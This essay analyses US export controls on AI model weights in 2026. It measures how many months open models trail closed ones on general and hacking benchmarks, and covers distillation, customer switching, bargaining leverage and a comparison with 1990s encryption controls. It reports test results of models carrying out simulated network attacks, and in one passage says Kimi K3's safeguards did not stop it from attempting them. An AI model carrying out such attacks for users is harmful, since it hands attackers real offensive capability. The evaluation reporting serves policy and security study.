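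The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind Fable 5, the first closed model to reach Ergo's score. Amazon's report on Fable 5's safeguards had prompted the June order, and within six months Amazon had published weights of about the same general ability.

The gap is usually longer for hacking. The table includes hacking estimates from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by AISI, the British government's testers. It also includes a general estimate by Epoch AI, the research group that published Barry's work.

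| Estimate (2026) | Ability | Open models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General | The best since January, on average | 4 months |
| Raschka, December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| AISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

AISI had found that open models trailed closed ones in hacking by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. All these figures may be somewhat too low, because laboratories have unreleased closed models. Public benchmarks can also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions are harder to train for.

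In joint British and American tests in July, the open model Kimi K3 did clearly worse than the best closed models. CAISI (2026) reports that it completed an entire simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, whereas the strongest closed models managed six or seven. It could therefore still sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network by itself if someone gave it a way in. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The estimate of its overall hacking ability is uncertain because it comes from a single benchmark.

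Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did much better. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it and Mythos 5 performed about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses, though neither completed the hardest one. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on June 9, and by November 4, 148 days later, anyone could download a model that performed about as well on these tests.

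### What a five-month delay is worth

An export control can keep an ability from people only until a comparable open model appears. For Mythos 5 that took about five months, and the June order lasted 18 days, or about 12 percent of that time.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concluded in June that it was too late to reserve these abilities for well-meaning users. That was premature, since the best open model was still several months behind. By December the claim was nearly true of Mythos 5, but not of newer closed models.

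The limit applies to each model separately. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, points out that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. A government that controlled every new leading model could therefore keep a lead of some months indefinitely, even though each ability eventually became public.

The value of that lead depends on the type of danger. Software companies can repair a great deal in five months, but not everything. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October, well after the defenders' head start had ended. A five-month delay would be much less useful against a model that could help make a biological weapon, because vaccines and disease monitoring usually take longer to prepare than a software fix.

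Criminals benefit most from a comparable open model, and they do not need a data center to use one because hosting companies rent open models by the request. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for older closed models of similar ability. A criminal who wants to avoid a hosting company's records can wait for a model small enough to run on consumer hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that such models match the leading models within a year.

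### Theft, training on outputs and independent development

Export controls deter theft only indirectly, by making developers protect weights better, as the security conditions in the 2025 rule would have done. A single stolen copy is enough to defeat the control. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) cited the leak of Meta's LLaMA as a reason to plan for weights eventually becoming widely available. But Meta had sent LLaMA to many outside researchers, while developers of today's leading closed models share their weights with very few people. No theft of such a model's weights appears to have become public.

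A rival can also train a model on a better model's answers, without access to its weights. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 this way from Anthropic's Fable model, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). If Kratsios meant that most of the training was done this way, the dates make this unlikely. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, Fable 5 had been publicly available for only about 18 days, three before the order and fifteen after Anthropic restored access. That could be long enough to collect answers for the final stages of training, but hardly long enough to build such a large model from the beginning.

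The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* suggests that this kind of training may explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. That would make sense if Fable 5's safeguards had blocked the most dangerous answers. However, Kimi K3.1 Pro's results show that the weakness did not last. A control on weights alone does nothing to stop training on a model's outputs. Closing suspicious accounts does more, and developers can do that without a license requirement.

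Finally, a rival with enough chips and skilled researchers can develop a comparable model independently, and in that case controls on chips matter more than controls on weights. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favors controls, lists "model know-how" as worth restricting, along with chips, memory and networks. It argues that such restrictions delay China and give the United States time to deploy its own AI.

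Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) is more doubtful that controls work, because developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms and Chinese laboratories have adapted to the shortage of chips. Just Security takes a middle position, that controls may delay rivals but can no longer determine who leads in AI. The measured gap fits this view best, since Chinese laboratories have far less computing power and are still behind, but only by months.

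### Whether denial drives customers to Chinese models

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that denying access could weaken the American AI industry, whose lead the control is supposed to protect. When the United States shows that access to a model can end overnight, foreign governments and companies learn that depending on American AI is risky, and the easiest alternatives to find are Chinese open models.

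On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to the model they choose, Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. The two percentages are not directly comparable, since the second leaves out less popular models. The rise is still real, because OpenRouter's own study of its traffic, written with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that these models reached nearly 30 percent of all usage in some weeks of 2025.

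Graylin and Rosenwasser use the figures mainly to argue that chip controls pushed China into building cheap models and giving them away. Most of the rise came before the June order, so the figures are not evidence about it. OpenRouter's figures also exclude customers who buy directly from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and they measure text processed rather than money spent, which makes cheap models look more important.

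Graylin and Rosenwasser's examples of reactions to the order are weaker still. Z.ai's June release of GLM-5.2 fits its usual pace, since a timeline in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) dates GLM-5 to February and GLM-5.3 to August. Rio de Janeiro's city government published its model, built on Alibaba's Qwen, only two days after the order, too soon to be a response. The national projects that Graylin and Rosenwasser mention in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had already chosen Qwen in 2025.

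Sakana reacted to the controls by promising a model free of export-control risk. The promise shows that the company expected customers to be worried, but not that any of them switched. Since Sakana is Japanese, a customer who did switch to it would not have moved to a Chinese supplier.

Customers also had ordinary reasons to switch to open models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in September that the best open model was three points behind the best closed model on a general index and cost 60 percent as much.

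A researcher could show that the order caused customers to switch to non-American models by comparing American and foreign customers of the same US developers. Both groups lost Fable 5 for 19 days, but foreign customers have more reason to fear another order. If they moved their spending to non-American models faster than similar American customers did from June onward, and kept doing so after Fable 5 returned, fear of another order would be a good explanation, especially if some of their contracts or tenders mentioned the first one. Usage of Fable 5 alone would reveal little, because the model had been out for three days when the order came and few customers had built anything on it. Developers and cloud companies have the necessary data, but none appears to have published this comparison.

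The argument is more convincing as a prediction. A bank in Tokyo might overlook one short interruption, but a second or a longer one would give it a strong reason to find another supplier.

### Bargaining power

Substitutes also reduce what a government can demand in return for access. The June order brought commitments from Anthropic, which had a product to restore and no other regulator to turn to. But no foreign government is known to have conceded anything, and Britain's request for an exemption was unsuccessful.

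A country that expects a comparable open model within five months has little reason to make a lasting concession for a closed one, unless it needs the newest model continuously. The United States has even less leverage when it acts alone. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) examines present controls on China in light of CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated export controls during the Cold War. CoCom's members worked from common lists, whereas the United States imposed the June order alone, and on allies as well as rivals.

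### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The US government had tried to control easily copied software before. In the early 1990s it treated strong encryption as a munition so that its intelligence agencies could read foreign communications. Companies could generally export mass-market programs only with keys of up to 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a longer key is much harder to guess. Netscape offered Americans a web browser with 128-bit keys and gave most foreigners a 40-bit version.

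The weaker version soon proved inadequate. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used idle computers to decrypt a message encrypted by Netscape's export browser in eight days. The government moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list in 1996 and allowed 56-bit exports by companies that promised to develop a way for officials to recover keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

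By the late 1990s, foreigners could get strong encryption from outside the United States. Phil Zimmermann's program PGP had spread abroad soon after its release in 1991. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of them strong. American companies complained of lost sales, online shopping needed secure connections, and the government was losing in court. In January 2000, the Commerce Department let companies export consumer encryption of any key length to most of the world after a technical review.

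The old rules did damage long afterward. In 2015 researchers discovered that many websites still accepted the weak export keys and that an attacker could trick some modern browsers into using them.

The comparison between encryption and model weights holds best once an open model of similar ability exists, because a control then loses American sellers business without keeping that ability from anyone. Before then, the comparison is weaker because AI needs far more hardware. A few good programmers could write strong encryption from published mathematics and run it on an ordinary computer, but training a leading model takes a vast number of chips, and even running Kimi K3 takes dozens. Governments can therefore slow a rival's AI by restricting hardware, which was never a realistic way to stop encryption. This difference matters less for small users, who can rent an open model or wait for one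 that runs on a home computer.

Model weights also differ from encryption in the dangers they pose. Encryption mostly protects the people who use it, so its spread made most of them safer. A model that is good at hacking helps attackers as well as defenders, which gives a government a better reason to want to delay its spread than it had with encryption.

### Where controls can still work

Khawam's claim that export controls still work at the right chokepoints fits this evidence. For American weights, the time to act is before publication, when a license requirement could set security conditions and limit which foreign data centers receive the weights. The requirement would not apply to the Chinese laboratories that publish the most capable open models.

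Governments can also restrict chips, since even someone who has the weights needs hardware to run them. This hinders a state that wants to run thousands of copies more than a criminal who needs one. Governments could also require hosting companies to check who uses the most capable open models. Determined users could avoid these checks by running the models themselves, but the companies would have records of the other users.

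Gomes (2026) warns in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people toward services with less oversight. The paper's evidence concerns smuggled chips and employees who use banned chatbots, so it supports the mechanism but does not show how many users of a restricted model would switch to such services. The warning is still a good reason to give foreign defenders licensed access from the beginning.

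A control based on the measured gap between closed and open models would cover the weights of new leading models and any versions without safeguards, and would end for each model once an open model had caught up. ECCN 4E091 came close to this by exempting closed models below the level of the best open model, but it defined that level by the number of operations used in training. A new rule could instead use hacking and biology tests, which measure the dangers directly.
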